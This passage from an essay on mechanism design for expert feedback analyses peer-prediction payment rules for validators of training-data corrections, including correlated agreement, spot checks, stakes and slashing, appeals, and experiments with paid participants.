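The rule works less well when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose validators grade corrections from 1 to 5. When one validator gives a 1, the other is more likely than usual to give a 2, but a 1 and a 2 don't count as a match. Two validators can then raise their scores by both reporting 1 for any correction they think deserves a 1 or a 2.

Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this problem is in 325,523 peer assessments by students on 17 online courses. Exact matching rewards honesty when each grade makes every other grade less likely. Among the 104 questions they examined, this condition held for about a third of those with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

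Their solution, correlated agreement, changes what counts as a match. For every pair of answers i and j, the operator calculates

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j),

where P(i, j) is the chance that two honest validators give answers i and j to the same item, and P(i)P(j) is the chance that they give them to different items. If Δ is positive, the pair counts as a match. A 1 and a 2 would then count, while a 1 and a 5 would not. The rest of the rule stays the same, with a point for a match on the same item and a deduction for a match on different items.

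In the proof, the average score when everyone is honest is the sum of all the positive values of Δ. No strategy can score higher on average, even if the validators coordinate. A validator who gives the same answer whatever she sees has an average score of zero, because her score adds up complete columns of Δ and the values in each column sum to zero.

Shnayder and colleagues call this property informed truthfulness. A rule has it if everyone telling the truth pays at least as much on average as any other combination of strategies, and strictly more than any combination in which someone votes without examining the work. Other combinations may pay as much as honesty if everyone has examined the work.

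These ties matter to a buyer of expert knowledge. If conservators often confuse hide glue with fish glue, one conservator's report of either glue makes a colleague more likely to report each of them. Correlated agreement then treats the two answers as interchangeable, so a validator who can tell them apart earns nothing extra for reporting the right one. About half of the questions in the course data had no interchangeable grades, and for those questions honest reporting was the best-paid strategy, apart from some coordinated relabelling.

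### The lone expert under the new rule

Correlated agreement deals with validators who vote without looking at the correction, but an expert with unusual judgments may still lose money. If each vote is used equally often in a bonus comparison and in a deduction, its average payoff is the probability that a colleague votes the same way on that correction, minus the share of all votes that go that way.

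For the sound correction that only 30 percent of validators would recognise, the conservator earns 0.30 − 0.68 = −0.38 if she votes "sound" and 0.70 − 0.32 = 0.38 if she votes "unsound" with the crowd. Voting honestly therefore earns her 0.76 points less, compared with 0.40 less under plain agreement scoring. The gap is larger because "unsound" is the rarer verdict overall, so matching on it scores higher.

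She does better when she spots a flaw that only 30 percent would notice. "Unsound" then earns 0.30 − 0.32, or −0.02, and "sound" earns 0.02, so she loses only 0.04 by answering honestly. When most corrections are sound, the rule penalizes a lone objector lightly and a lone supporter heavily. This helps catch errors, but it doesn't help someone who submits an unfamiliar correction.

Informed truthfulness doesn't cover a validator who knows that a correction is sound but that few people will recognize this. The model lets a validator find out only that a correction is sound or that it is unsound, so the rule can't reward her for knowing more.

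Contested cases also fall outside the guarantee. With two possible answers, the guarantee holds even if validators differ in skill, as long as every pair tends to agree more often than chance. Two conservators from opposing schools of restoration may agree less often than chance. If the operator pairs them, both lose money on average by being honest.

### When a cheap signal pays better than judgement

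Validators who always vote "sound" score zero because their votes never vary. They can raise their score by all copying a shared source whose answers do vary, such as a popular chatbot. Suppose the source's answer is "sound" for 70 percent of corrections. The validators then agree on every correction, but their votes on two different corrections match only 0.70² + 0.30², or 58 percent, of the time. Their score is 0.42, more than three times that of honest validators.

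| What the validators do | Agreement on the same correction | Agreement on different corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "sound" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Judge honestly, 80% accurate | 68% | 56.5% | 0.115 |
| Judge honestly, never wrong | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |
| Copy a source that says "sound" 70% of the time | 100% | 58% | 0.42 |

Even validators who never made a mistake would earn less than the copiers, because the rule pays for variety as well as agreement, and accurate votes are fairly uniform when 80 percent of corrections are sound. The copiers could take their votes from a source that requires no knowledge of harpsichords, such as a test that marks a correction sound whenever its text exceeds a certain length.

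Gao and colleagues prove that no rule can remove this problem in general if it uses only participants' reports, works for three or more people and doesn't require the operator to know how honest reports are correlated. For every such rule, there is a situation in which honesty is not the best-paid equilibrium for everyone. If careful judgement takes effort, there is also a situation in which every participant would be better off reporting the effortless signal.

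The operator sees only votes, so the payments cannot depend on how validators arrived at them. Suppose the rule can elicit two patterns of correlated votes, and the first pays at least as well as the second. The first pattern could come from glancing at the length of a correction, and the second from reading it carefully. If careful reading takes more effort, validators will prefer to glance.

This result rules out a guarantee, but good outcomes could still occur by luck. Shnayder and colleagues discuss the same threat and show that it does no harm if honest judgement scores higher than any low-effort signal could. In the example, copying a shared source would pay less than honest work only if the source gave the same verdict more than about 94 percent of the time, and that ignores the effort honest work takes. Laboratory studies disagree about whether people find the profitable bad equilibria,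 but validators with access to the same chatbot could reach one simply by copying its answers.

An operator who knew which low-effort signal voters might rely on could try to discount it, for example by paying only for agreement beyond what a chatbot's answers would predict. Gao and colleagues instead recommend checking some of the votes against a trusted evaluator's judgement.

### Swapped labels

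Validators could also agree to say "sound" when they mean "unsound" and vice versa. Their reports would match in the same cases as before, so they would earn exactly what honest validators earn, but the panel would pass bad corrections and slash the stakes behind good ones.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if an operator doesn't know how people's information is distributed, then for any payment rule and any way of swapping the labels, there is a situation in which swapping pays at least as much as telling the truth. This is because the operator can't tell honest validators in one situation from validators with swapped labels in the mirror-image situation. Zheng and colleagues note that multi-task rules for multiple-choice questions have the same weakness.

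For a pass-or-fail vote this is mostly a theoretical worry. Everyone would have to swap at once, for no extra money, which Kong and Schoenebeck consider unlikely in practice, as do Shnayder and colleagues. Still, the operator can infer from a high score alone only that the votes carry shared information, and has to assume that "pass" and "fail" have their usual meanings.

Kong and Schoenebeck also designed the Disagreement Mechanism, which comes close to what their proof allows. It collects votes and forecasts, then pays each person for agreeing with others and the group as a whole for disagreement between people with different information. People who collude agree too much, which reduces the group's payment. If everyone uses the same strategy, only swapping the labels pays as well as honesty. However, the proof assumes that each participant has only one private impression of the item, so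 it offers no protection against people reporting a signal that takes less effort to observe.

### The need for many similar items

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can run with two validators and three corrections. Correlated agreement needs no more than that if the operator already knows which answers tend to occur together. Otherwise the operator has to estimate this from the votes, and Shnayder and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of items that grows with the cube of the number of possible answers. Going from two answers to a five-point scale requires about 16 times as many items, and halving the permitted error requires four times as many.

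The corrections in a batch also have to look alike before anyone examines them. Suppose half of them correct dates and half give repair advice. Validators could call every date sound and all the advice unsound without reading any of it. They would agree on every correction, but their verdicts on two different corrections would match only half the time, so they would score about 0.5. The operator could prevent this by scoring dates and advice in separate batches, but each batch would then be smaller. A field that produces a dozen corrections about soundboards a year doesn't have enough to divide this way.

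*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) avoids the need for similar items by asking many people about a single one. Participants arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and state their probability that, say, the correction is sound. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last person has seen the most information, so her forecast stands in for the truth. Earlier participants earn money if they moved the forecast closer to hers, while the last few receive a flat fee. Participants earn nothing from the score if none of them adds information.

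This design would suit unusual corrections, but it needs a large pool of informed people who start from the same beliefs and whose information is independent given the truth. A niche field may have only a few qualified judges. If they all learned the same mistaken rule, the last forecaster will probably share the mistake, and the market will reward people for moving towards it. The forecasts must also be public, so the scheme would have to give up sealed voting.

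### What changes when validators can lose a stake

The guarantees so far concern average scores. They assume that a validator cares only about her average earnings, not about risk. This assumption is reasonable when the operator pays small bonuses over many tasks, but less convincing when validators have deposited money they can lose.

In the example, an honest validator gains an average of 0.115 points per bonus item under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If careful judgement costs her $5, each point must be worth more than $43 to cover it. At $50 a point, she earns $5.76 on average, or 76 cents after the cost of her effort. But the risk is large, because she gains $50 on 30 percent of bonus items and loses $50 on 18 percent. If she and her colleague both say "sound" every time, they score exactly zero with no work and no risk, which many people would prefer.

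Operators often slash a stake only when a score falls below a cut-off, so the payment no longer rises in proportion to the score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can reverse the incentive to answer honestly under correlated agreement. With two items, for example, an honest validator sometimes receives the lowest possible score, while one who gives the same answer to both never does.

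A larger batch has the same problem. Suppose the operator scores ten corrections by averaging over all the ways to pair them. An honest validator with an honest colleague gets a negative score about 20 percent of the time, while a validator who says "sound" ten times gets exactly zero, whatever her colleague does. Slashing negative scores would therefore punish some honest validators but never the one who always says "sound". Slashing scores of zero as well would catch her, but honest validators would then lose their stakes in 29 percent of batches. With a hundred corrections, the chance of a negative honest score falls below 1 percent, so the problem is worst where similar items are scarce.

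Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter standard, first-order stochastic dominance. When a validator's colleague is honest, being honest must give her at least as high a chance of scoring t or more as any other strategy would, for every cut-off t. If a rule meets this standard, honesty is best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, however much she dislikes risk and wherever the operator sets the cut-off.

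None of the established rules examined meets the standard without strong assumptions. Rewarding plain agreement meets it if each validator's colleague is most likely to have seen the same thing she did, whatever that was. The running example narrowly fails this condition, because a validator who finds a correction unsound sees only a 50% chance that her colleague agrees.

A lottery can keep any truthful rule truthful whatever participants' attitudes to risk, provided its scores have an upper and a lower limit. The operator converts the score into a probability of winning a fixed prize or, in a staking scheme, of keeping the stake. Only two outcomes are possible, so everyone wants a higher probability of the better one. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had already suggested this for risk-averse participants.

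However, the lottery rewards effort only very weakly. If a validator with a score of −1 always loses her stake and one with a score of 1 always keeps it, a blank voter keeps hers 50 percent of the time and an honest validator 55.8 percent. The operator would have to put about $87 at stake on each lottery to make $5 worth of care worthwhile, even for a risk-neutral validator. Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise by splitting the items into groups, running a separate lottery for each and averaging the results. This again works best with many items.

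### Enforced agreement

Under enforced agreement, Zhang and colleagues' own rule, the operator decides before the voting how many of a validator's votes will count as "sound" and how many as "unsound". If she says "sound" too often, the operator flips some of those votes at random. The operator then scores the adjusted votes by plain agreement with another validator.

Suppose the operator sets a quota of seven "sound" and three "unsound" votes for ten corrections. A validator whose honest votes fit the quota can expect to match an honest colleague on about 6.9 of the ten. If she instead votes "sound" on all ten, the operator flips three votes at random, and she can expect about 5.7 matches. Overusing the popular answer no longer helps her because the operator reverses the excess votes without knowing which ones she would most want to keep.

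When there are two possible answers, Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule meets their standard under any quota, provided that honest validators agree more often than chance. If a validator calls a sound-looking correction unsound, the quota requires that one that looked unsound to her count as sound. Each such swap makes her votes less likely to match those of other validators.

They also ran simulations based on real labels for chemical compounds, with 50 simulated workers and 500 tasks. Enforced agreement combined with a bonus for scores above a cut-off was the cheapest way to obtain a given level of effort. No real workers faced these payments, and the simulated workers had no access to a signal that takes little effort to observe.

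With three possible answers, the guarantee holds only under a much narrower condition. It also doesn't extend to tournaments, where the operator might slash the lowest-ranked tenth of validators. Because validators' scores are correlated, a dishonest strategy can lower a validator's scores overall and still improve their rank. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem open.

The theorem assumes that the colleague is honest, which may be its most serious limitation for staked panels. Suppose every validator votes "sound" on everything and the operator compares each person's adjusted votes with a colleague's original ones. Each validator then gets exactly seven matches out of ten, slightly more than honest validators average, with no risk. Enforced agreement therefore protects an honest panel from a member who dislikes risk, but it doesn't stop the whole panel from voting "sound" on everything.

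### A proposal for preference labels

Most of this theory concerns labels and grades, but developers often train models on preferences between pairs of answers. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, addresses that case. It models annotators who choose how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully. It uses the same assumptions about preferences that developers make when they train a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer.

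They define three properties that a good payment rule should have: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. They also propose a framework, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three. The definitions and the proposal are useful, but an operator can't yet rely on the framework to guarantee these properties.

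The first property sounds especially demanding. If it means that voting without looking is never an equilibrium, it conflicts with Waggoner and Chen's finding that such equilibria are virtually impossible to avoid without verification. A proof would presumably have to use some special feature of preferences, perhaps their consistency. Someone who prefers animal glue to epoxy and epoxy to white glue should also prefer animal glue to white glue. An annotator who clicks at random will eventually violate this rule, but one who always picks the longer answer will not.

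## Theory: what a few trusted checks add

No payment rule based only on participants' reports can reliably prevent validators from coordinating on a signal that takes little effort to read, so Gao and colleagues have the operator ask a trusted expert to judge a random sample of corrections. When a validator votes on a sampled correction, her pay for that vote depends on whether it matches the expert's verdict. She gets a flat fee for every other vote. She doesn't know which votes the operator will check, so she has to treat each one as if it might be checked.

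Her pay doesn't depend on her colleagues' votes, so if the other four members of a panel copy a chatbot, she loses nothing by disagreeing with them. If the checks are frequent enough to make her effort worthwhile, honest work is her best choice whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. Under peer prediction, honesty is her best choice only if the others are honest too. Gao and colleagues had already used the flat-fee scheme in a large university class, where students graded each other's work and teaching assistants marked a sample. They report that it worked well over three years.

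The trusted expert may make mistakes, but the theory requires those mistakes to be unbiased. It also requires that a validator who knew she would be checked would rather do the work than cast her best effortless vote. If she could judge a correction's quality perfectly from its length, no amount of checking would make her read it, and the operator would have no reason to want her to.

If the checker shares the field's mistakes and has never come across the problem with the old repair, the conservator who has will still earn more by hiding what she knows. Now suppose the checker examines the instrument itself and reaches the right verdict 95 percent of the time. The conservator is 90 percent sure of her correction, so it has about an 86 percent chance of approval. With a $10 reward and a $40 slash, she would earn $3 on average by submitting it to this checker and lose $10 on average by sending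 it to the panel.

### Why peer prediction can increase the number of checks

Gao and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of peer-prediction rules, an operator who uses them to score unchecked votes needs at least as many trusted checks as one who pays a flat fee for those votes.

Suppose care costs a validator $5 per vote, and a careful vote earns on average $50 more than a copied one when the operator checks it. If the operator pays a flat fee for unchecked votes, checking 10 percent of votes is enough, because 10 percent of $50 is $5. Suppose instead that the operator pays for unchecked votes by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, at $10 a point. In the earlier example, validators who copied a shared source scored 0.42 and honest ones 0.115, so copiers earn $3.05 more on each unchecked vote. The checks have to make up for that as well as the cost of care, so honest validators earn as much as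 copiers only when the operator checks about 15 percent of votes. A lone validator among copiers needs a rate of about 17 percent before she earns more by voting carefully.

The theorem applies if voting by the low-effort signal would still be an equilibrium under the peer-prediction rule when careful judgement took no effort and the operator never checked. That equilibrium must also pay everyone at least as much as honesty does, and someone more. Under these conditions, however much effort careful judgement actually takes, the combined scheme needs at least as many checks to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium as the flat-fee scheme needs to make honesty a dominant strategy. The flat-fee scheme therefore gives a stronger guarantee with no more checks.

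Gao and colleagues check the rules from a dozen papers, including Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement, and find that all meet the condition. They assume a low-effort signal that everyone sees identically and that takes each possible value equally often. Validators could produce one by hashing the text of a correction and deriving a vote from the result. A later summary, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020), adds a more natural route. Students who can't agree on one superficial feature of an essay may still arrive at similar grades by combining several, such as length, spelling and vocabulary.

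Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply in *Spot Check Equivalence* that the condition nearly assumes the conclusion. When effort is free, any checking makes honesty worthwhile under the flat-fee scheme. The condition is that peer prediction pays more for copying in the same situation, so adding it predictably doesn't help. They also object that Gao and colleagues hold the payments fixed, when an operator could make the necessary share of checks as small as she likes by raising the payments on checked items.

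Peer prediction does well in Xu and colleagues' simulations, where 50 workers label 500 items, with five workers on each item. At a moderately high level of effort, plain agreement scoring motivates the workers better than checking 60 percent of the items against the truth, and correlated agreement does slightly worse than checking half. But these workers always report what they see, and those who make no effort guess independently at random, so none of them can copy a chatbot. Xu and colleagues accept that cheap signals exist in many real settings, and mention people who label a model's answers by how authoritative they sound. For a panel of experts who can all consult the same chatbot, Gao and colleagues' assumption seems closer to the truth.

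### What the stake contributes

The point about raising payments matters a great deal for staking. Let c be the cost of careful work and p the share of items that the operator checks. Let d be the amount by which care raises a validator's chance of agreeing with the check, compared with her best careless strategy. She earns R if she agrees with the check and loses L if she doesn't. Care then adds pd(R + L) to her average pay, so it is worthwhile only if

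R + L ≥ c/(pd).

The left side is the gap between the reward and the slash, that is, how much better off she is when the check goes her way. If care costs $5, the operator needs these gaps:

| Share of items checked | Care adds 15 points of agreement (d = 0.15) | Care adds 3 points (d = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $33 | $167 |
| 10% | $333 | $1,667 |
| 1% | $3,333 | $16,667 |

The operator could create the gap with rewards alone, but that is expensive. Suppose careful validators agree with the check 80 percent of the time and careless ones 65 percent. If the operator checks a tenth of the votes and pays about $333 for each agreement, a careful validator earns an average of $26.67 per vote for $5 worth of care. Checking less often doesn't reduce this average, because the prize has to grow as checks become rarer.

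With a stake, the operator can make the whole gap a penalty. She pays $11.67 for every vote and slashes $333 when a check goes against it. A careful validator loses an average of $6.67 per vote to slashing and keeps $5, which just covers the effort, while a careless one keeps nothing on average. Xu and colleagues observe that harsh enough penalties let an operator motivate people with very few checks, but that most real applications can't use such penalties because nobody's payoff may fall below zero. A deposit removes this obstacle, which is probably the best theoretical argument for staking in expert feedback.

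The required stakes are still large for the work involved. With 1 percent checking, a conservator would have to risk $3,333 on a vote that takes $5 worth of her time. With 10 percent checking, the stake falls to $333, but even if the checker never errs, a careful validator has a one in three chance of losing that amount at least once in twenty votes.

Disagreement among the trusted experts makes matters worse, because it reduces d. If the checker is right with probability t on pass-or-fail questions, and her errors are independent of the validators', then

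d = (gain in accuracy from care) × (2t − 1).

When care raises accuracy by 15 points and the checker is right 60 percent of the time, d falls to 0.03. Two such checkers would agree on only 52 percent of items, when chance alone would give 50. Psychiatrists have done little better on some diagnoses. For d = 0.03, the formula gives a stake of $1,667 with 10 percent checking. Under these conditions, a careful validator has a 59 percent chance of losing her stake at least once in twenty votes, and a careless one 62 percent. The incentive is correct on average, but validators who lose their stakes would have good reason to call the penalties largely a matter of luck.

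### The base-rate trap

The $333 figure is based on the assumption that a careless validator agrees with the check only 65 percent of the time. But if 80 percent of corrections are sound, a validator who always votes "sound" is right 80 percent of the time, as often as one who reads every correction and judges 80 percent of them correctly. Reading then doesn't increase agreement with the check, so d is zero and no stake is large enough, even if the operator checks every item and the checker never errs. The operator also can't tell these two validators apart by ranking them on their percentage of correct votes.

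Gao and colleagues avoid this trap by applying Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction to the trusted verdicts. Always saying "sound" then scores zero on average, while the validator who reads scores 0.19 points (0.8 for matching the trusted verdict on the checked item, minus about 0.61 for matching trusted verdicts on different items). If 10 percent of items are checked, each point must be worth about $260 to cover the $5 cost of reading carefully.

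The operator could also plant corrections she knows to be bad until half the items are unsound, so that always answering "sound" is right only half the time. In a niche field, though, somebody has to write bad corrections that an expert might submit. If the planted corrections are too obvious, validators will learn to catch them and approve the rest.

### A simulation with audits

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, simulated staking and random checks together. Their framework shares out the revenue from AI-generated images, and the simulation models the companies that supply the computing power, which could save money by skipping part of the job. In each of 500 rounds, 100 suppliers choose between "honest" and "cheat", learning by trial and error which pays better.

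| Arrangement | Honest choices at the end |
|---|---|
| No audits and no stake | 1.2% |
| Every job audited, with full slashing | 98.8% |
| Stake with 10% of jobs audited | 89.1% |
| The same, with reputation added | 95.7% |

The first two figures are about as extreme as the program allows, because even in the last round each supplier picks at random about 2.4 percent of the time, and half of those picks land on the choice it would otherwise avoid. Practically every supplier had therefore learned to cheat when there were no audits and not to cheat when everything was audited. With stakes and 10 percent audits, roughly one in ten preferred to cheat. Shi and colleagues estimate that adding reputation had the same effect as raising the audit rate to about 14 percent. Here a supplier's reputation falls when it fails an audit, whereas in Huang and colleagues' scheme reputation falls when an auditor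 disagrees with the consensus.

They also report that when fewer than 5 percent of jobs face an audit, even a stake of fifteen times the job's revenue doesn't make honesty the better choice in 99 percent of the cases they sampled.

The simulation has a correct answer built in, so every audited cheat fails and every honest job passes. In the formula above, d equals 1. On average, cheating saves a supplier 48 percent of its revenue, so with 10 percent audits and full slashing the stake must exceed 3.8 times the revenue, leaving reputation aside. If an honest job were only 15 percentage points more likely to pass than a dishonest one, the stake would have to be about 31 times the revenue. The results are good evidence that stakes and occasional audits can deter a fault that any auditor would recognise, at least among simulated suppliers. They can't show whether a conservator's correction is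 good, or whether a checker would recognise a good one.

### Costly, late and disputed answers

Random checks are most useful when each check is expensive. Suppose a laboratory charges $400 to identify the glue in an old joint. Testing every correction would be too expensive, but testing one in ten costs $40 per correction on average, and testing one in a hundred costs $4. The operator can test less often by requiring a larger stake, and the formula gives how much larger it must be.

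She can also choose which corrections to test. Gao and colleagues suggest making the chance of a check depend on the votes, and later work with Hedayat Zarkoob and others shows how to do this for yes-or-no reports. The sample has to include some unanimous votes, because validators who copy the same source never disagree with each other, and testing only split votes would miss them.

Luca de Alfaro and colleagues extend the effect of a few checks by arranging participants in a tree. Trusted experts check the participants at the top, and those in each lower layer are paid for agreeing with the layer above. If the checks keep the top layer honest, honesty is the only equilibrium throughout the tree. Gao and colleagues note that everyone has to know which layer they are in. Mistakes in the top layer also spread to the layers below.

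In known-later cases, such as the prediction about the epoxy repair, the operator holds the stake until the outcome is known and needs no checker. Every correction eventually gets a score, so p is 1 and the necessary gap falls from $333 to $33. However, a conservator who submits twenty corrections a month and waits six months for each result has about $4,000 tied up at any time. Outcomes can also be missing or misleading, because nobody learns whether epoxy would have split unless somebody used it, and a bad repair can survive a mild winter.

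Each pending correction needs its own deposit. If one $33 stake covers a hundred of them, the contributor can lose it only once. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) analyses a related mistake in calculating the stakes of companies that run language models for customers and could secretly substitute a cheaper model. The usual calculation compares the saving from cheating once with the expected penalty. But if each slash takes only part of the stake, a company that gets caught has less to lose next time, while the saving stays the same.

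Suppose the operator audits 10 percent of jobs and slashes half the remaining stake each time it catches an expert shirking, and the future is discounted by 5 percent a round, mostly because the company may leave. By Shang and colleagues' formula, the expected penalty at the start must then be at least 1.95 times what the expert saves by shirking, whereas in the usual calculation it need only equal the saving. Taking the whole stake at the first offence removes the need for this larger penalty, but their model assumes that audits never err. If the checker is fallible, an expert could lose her whole stake over one disagreement. Requiring her to refill the stake before the next correction would keep the penalty constant without taking everything at once.

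Shang and colleagues also assume that the company collects its fee on delivery, because customers won't wait for an audit. Corrections for training data are rarely that urgent, so the operator can hold back the reward along with the stake and reach the same gap with a smaller deposit.

In contested cases, a trusted check is one more opinion. If the checker believes that old instruments should be playable, a conservator who would leave the wood alone does best to say what the checker would say. Thinking more carefully, by her own standards, may even lower her agreement with the check. In that case d is negative, and a larger stake pushes her further from her honest view. Gao and colleagues' requirement that the checker be unbiased has no clear meaning here, because there is no right answer to measure bias against.

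The operator can still ask the checker narrower questions. One is whether a correction accurately describes the properties of animal glue, which is a matter of fact. Another is whether some recognised school of conservation would defend the proposed repair, which is nearly a matter of fact. Slashing based on the answers would penalise ignorance and carelessness without settling which school is right. The training data would then have to record that experts differ, because the check can't determine which answer the model should prefer.

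### Who appoints the checker

The theory assumes a trusted expert, but someone has to choose her. If the operator appoints her and keeps the slashed stakes, it profits from every rejection. Sending that money elsewhere removes the conflict of interest, and drawing the sample to be checked by public lottery after the votes are in stops the operator from targeting particular contributors. If the contributors elect the expert instead, they will probably choose someone who shares the majority's views and will repeat the panel's mistakes with more authority.

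The checker also needs a flat fee, because paying her for agreeing with a second checker would restart the guessing game between checkers. Her honesty has to rest on something outside the scheme, such as a professional reputation or an employer. Rare checks make bribery a greater risk, because with 1 percent checking, $3,333 depends on each of her verdicts, and a worried contributor might offer her a share.

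An operator can at least measure how much a checker's noise weakens the scheme by having two checkers judge the same items separately. If each is right more often than not, with the same accuracy on sound and unsound items, and their errors are independent, noise multiplies d by √(2A − 1), where A is the share of items on which they agree. At 90 percent agreement, d keeps 89 percent of its size; at 70 percent, it keeps 63 percent; and at 52 percent, it keeps 20 percent. But two checkers who learned the same wrong rule will agree very often, and the test will make them look reliable.

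### What appeals can repair

Appeals let people who lost money choose which decisions get a closer check. Suppose the panel rejects the conservator's correction about the old repair, which costs her the $40 slash and the $10 reward. She can deposit $100 to have the checker who is right 95 percent of the time examine it, and she forfeits the deposit if she loses. With an 86 percent chance of recovering the $50, she gains $29 on average by appealing. Someone who had made the correction up would expect to lose money by appealing, so the deposit discourages most frivolous appeals.

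The prospect of an appeal also affects what she submits. If she can appeal, and would stay just as confident after a rejection, submitting the correction earns her about $1.60 on average instead of losing her $10. But she has to trust the appeal process before she deposits anything, and she needs $140 to spare.

The second judge has to know something the first panel didn't. A larger panel drawn from the same field can correct an error caused by an unrepresentative choice of panelists or a careless vote, but correcting a mistake that most of the field shares requires new evidence or a judge from outside the field.

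Appeals also fail to catch most wrongly accepted corrections. The contributor and the majority have been paid, so only a dissenting validator has a loss to appeal, and if everyone copied the same chatbot there is no dissenter. An operator could pay outsiders to challenge accepted corrections, but in a field with a dozen experts the likely challengers already sit on the panels. Random checks of accepted corrections are therefore still needed, even with a good appeals process. When schools of conservation disagree about a correction, a further appeal only changes which school makes the final decision.

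## Experiments with paid participants

Validators in the examples so far work out which answer pays best and then give it. When experimenters paid real people under these rules, many did the same if the rule was easy to follow.

### The Halloween game

Gao, Mao and colleagues ran what they call the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction (*Trick or Treat*, 2014). They recruited 1,988 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to play a game about Halloween. Each worker plays a child who visits a house with the other players and secretly receives either M&M's or gummy bears. M&M's make up 20 percent of the sweets at one type of house and 70 percent at the other, but the children don't know which type they are visiting. A clown then asks each child which sweet they got and pays them according to what the others claim.

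Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. The instructions listed every possible payment and explained that the clown couldn't check anyone's claim. Players earned $1 plus their average payment per round, which could be from 10 cents to $1.50.

In one version, which used plain agreement scoring, a player earned $1.50 for matching another player picked at random and 10 cents otherwise. Two honest players match 63 percent of the time, so they earn an average of 98 cents each. If everyone always says "gummy bears", they all earn $1.50. By the end, players in 36 percent of the games had settled on that answer, and players in fewer than 4 percent had settled on honesty. In an exit survey, players said they had coordinated on gummy bears because they were slightly more common than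 M&M's.

The average payment of $1.05 in this version implies that claims matched about 68 percent of the time. An operator who watched only the agreement rate would therefore have thought these players were doing better than honest ones.

Gao and colleagues also tried to discourage coordination. With four players, they could pay the most for matching exactly two of the other three, so that unanimous answers earned less than honest ones.

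| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Games that settled on fixed answers | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match one other player | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, all "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| The same, with more for matching on M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46%, all "M&M's" | 5% at most |
| Match exactly two of three others | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5%, split three to one | None |
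| The same, with very low pay for unanimity | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

The four-player rules stopped most groups from coordinating, but they didn't make people honest. Under the first of these rules, more than half the players answered almost at random. They claimed to have M&M's 54 percent of the time when they had them and 42 percent when they didn't.

Another 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round. Under three of the four peer-prediction rules, only 15 to 20 percent did. Gao and colleagues don't give the figure for the fourth, plain agreement scoring. Some of the difference may come from playing alone, since the flat-pay players never saw anyone else's claims.

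The game made coordination unusually easy. An operator could make it harder by drawing a new panel for each correction, which Gao and colleagues suggest testing. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that players were told the payoffs but nothing about the honest equilibrium, which a real operator would want to advertise. Reporting a sweet also takes no effort, which favours the flat fee.

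### Explaining the rule or vouching for it

Lehmann concludes from his review that nobody can yet recommend these rules for science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is "sparse and weak". He mainly blames their complexity. People can't respond to an incentive they don't understand, and most of the rules are so hard to explain that experimenters don't try. Instead, they use what Lehmann calls the "intimidation method", telling participants that honesty will earn them the most and leaving out the formula.

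Most tests of Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predict, have worked this way. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. They told one group that the scoring rule rewarded truthful answers and gave them a link to Prelec's paper, while the control group only answered the questions. The payments went to charity. The first group admitted to slightly more misconduct, probably because they were more honest, since few people have a reason to confess to something they didn't do.

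This result is hard to attribute to the formula. As Lehmann notes, the researchers also asked in the survey how many offenders would deny what they had done. The rule rewards honesty only if other people are honest too, so that question was about behaviour that would invalidate the researchers' assurance.

Just telling participants that honesty will be rewarded or detected can make them much more honest. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones, and in some experiments paid them a little for each name they claimed to recognise. People claimed to recognise more of the invented names when they were paid to, but this effect almost disappeared when the researchers told them that honest answers would earn them the most. Frank and colleagues (2017) asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls, with extra pay for heads and high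 numbers. Participants lied less after reading that researchers at MIT had helped develop an algorithm for detecting truth-telling.

One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments tested the rule more directly by giving participants no assurance but letting them see their scores change after each answer. Participants claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on, which suggests that people can learn from a rule they couldn't write down. However, Frank and colleagues found that showing people their scores added little once they had read about the algorithm.

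A staking scheme can't rely on an assurance for long, because someone about to risk $40 will want to know how she could lose it, and the assurance may turn out to be false. Lehmann describes a study by Zhou and colleagues (2019), who used Prelec's rule to score experts' forecasts of energy prices. For Australian oil prices, forecasts of a rise of 11 to 25 percent would have scored well, as would forecasts of 51 percent or more, but forecasts in between would have received a negative score. If the scheme had slashed stakes for negative scores, the experts who made those forecasts would have lost money.

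Operators therefore have to choose between agreement scoring, which is simple enough for everyone to understand but which the Halloween players understood well enough to exploit, and more sophisticated rules, which are harder to exploit but which many people can't follow. If those people answer honestly, it may be because they trust whoever is running the scheme.

### Predicting better forecasters

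The most encouraging large experiment asked people to predict the views of a group more skilled than themselves. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, a preprint without peer review, analysed forecasts from 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021 the participants answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. Everyone earned $5, and each of three randomly assigned groups could also win five $100 prizes:

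- 433 people learned that the winners would be drawn by lot.
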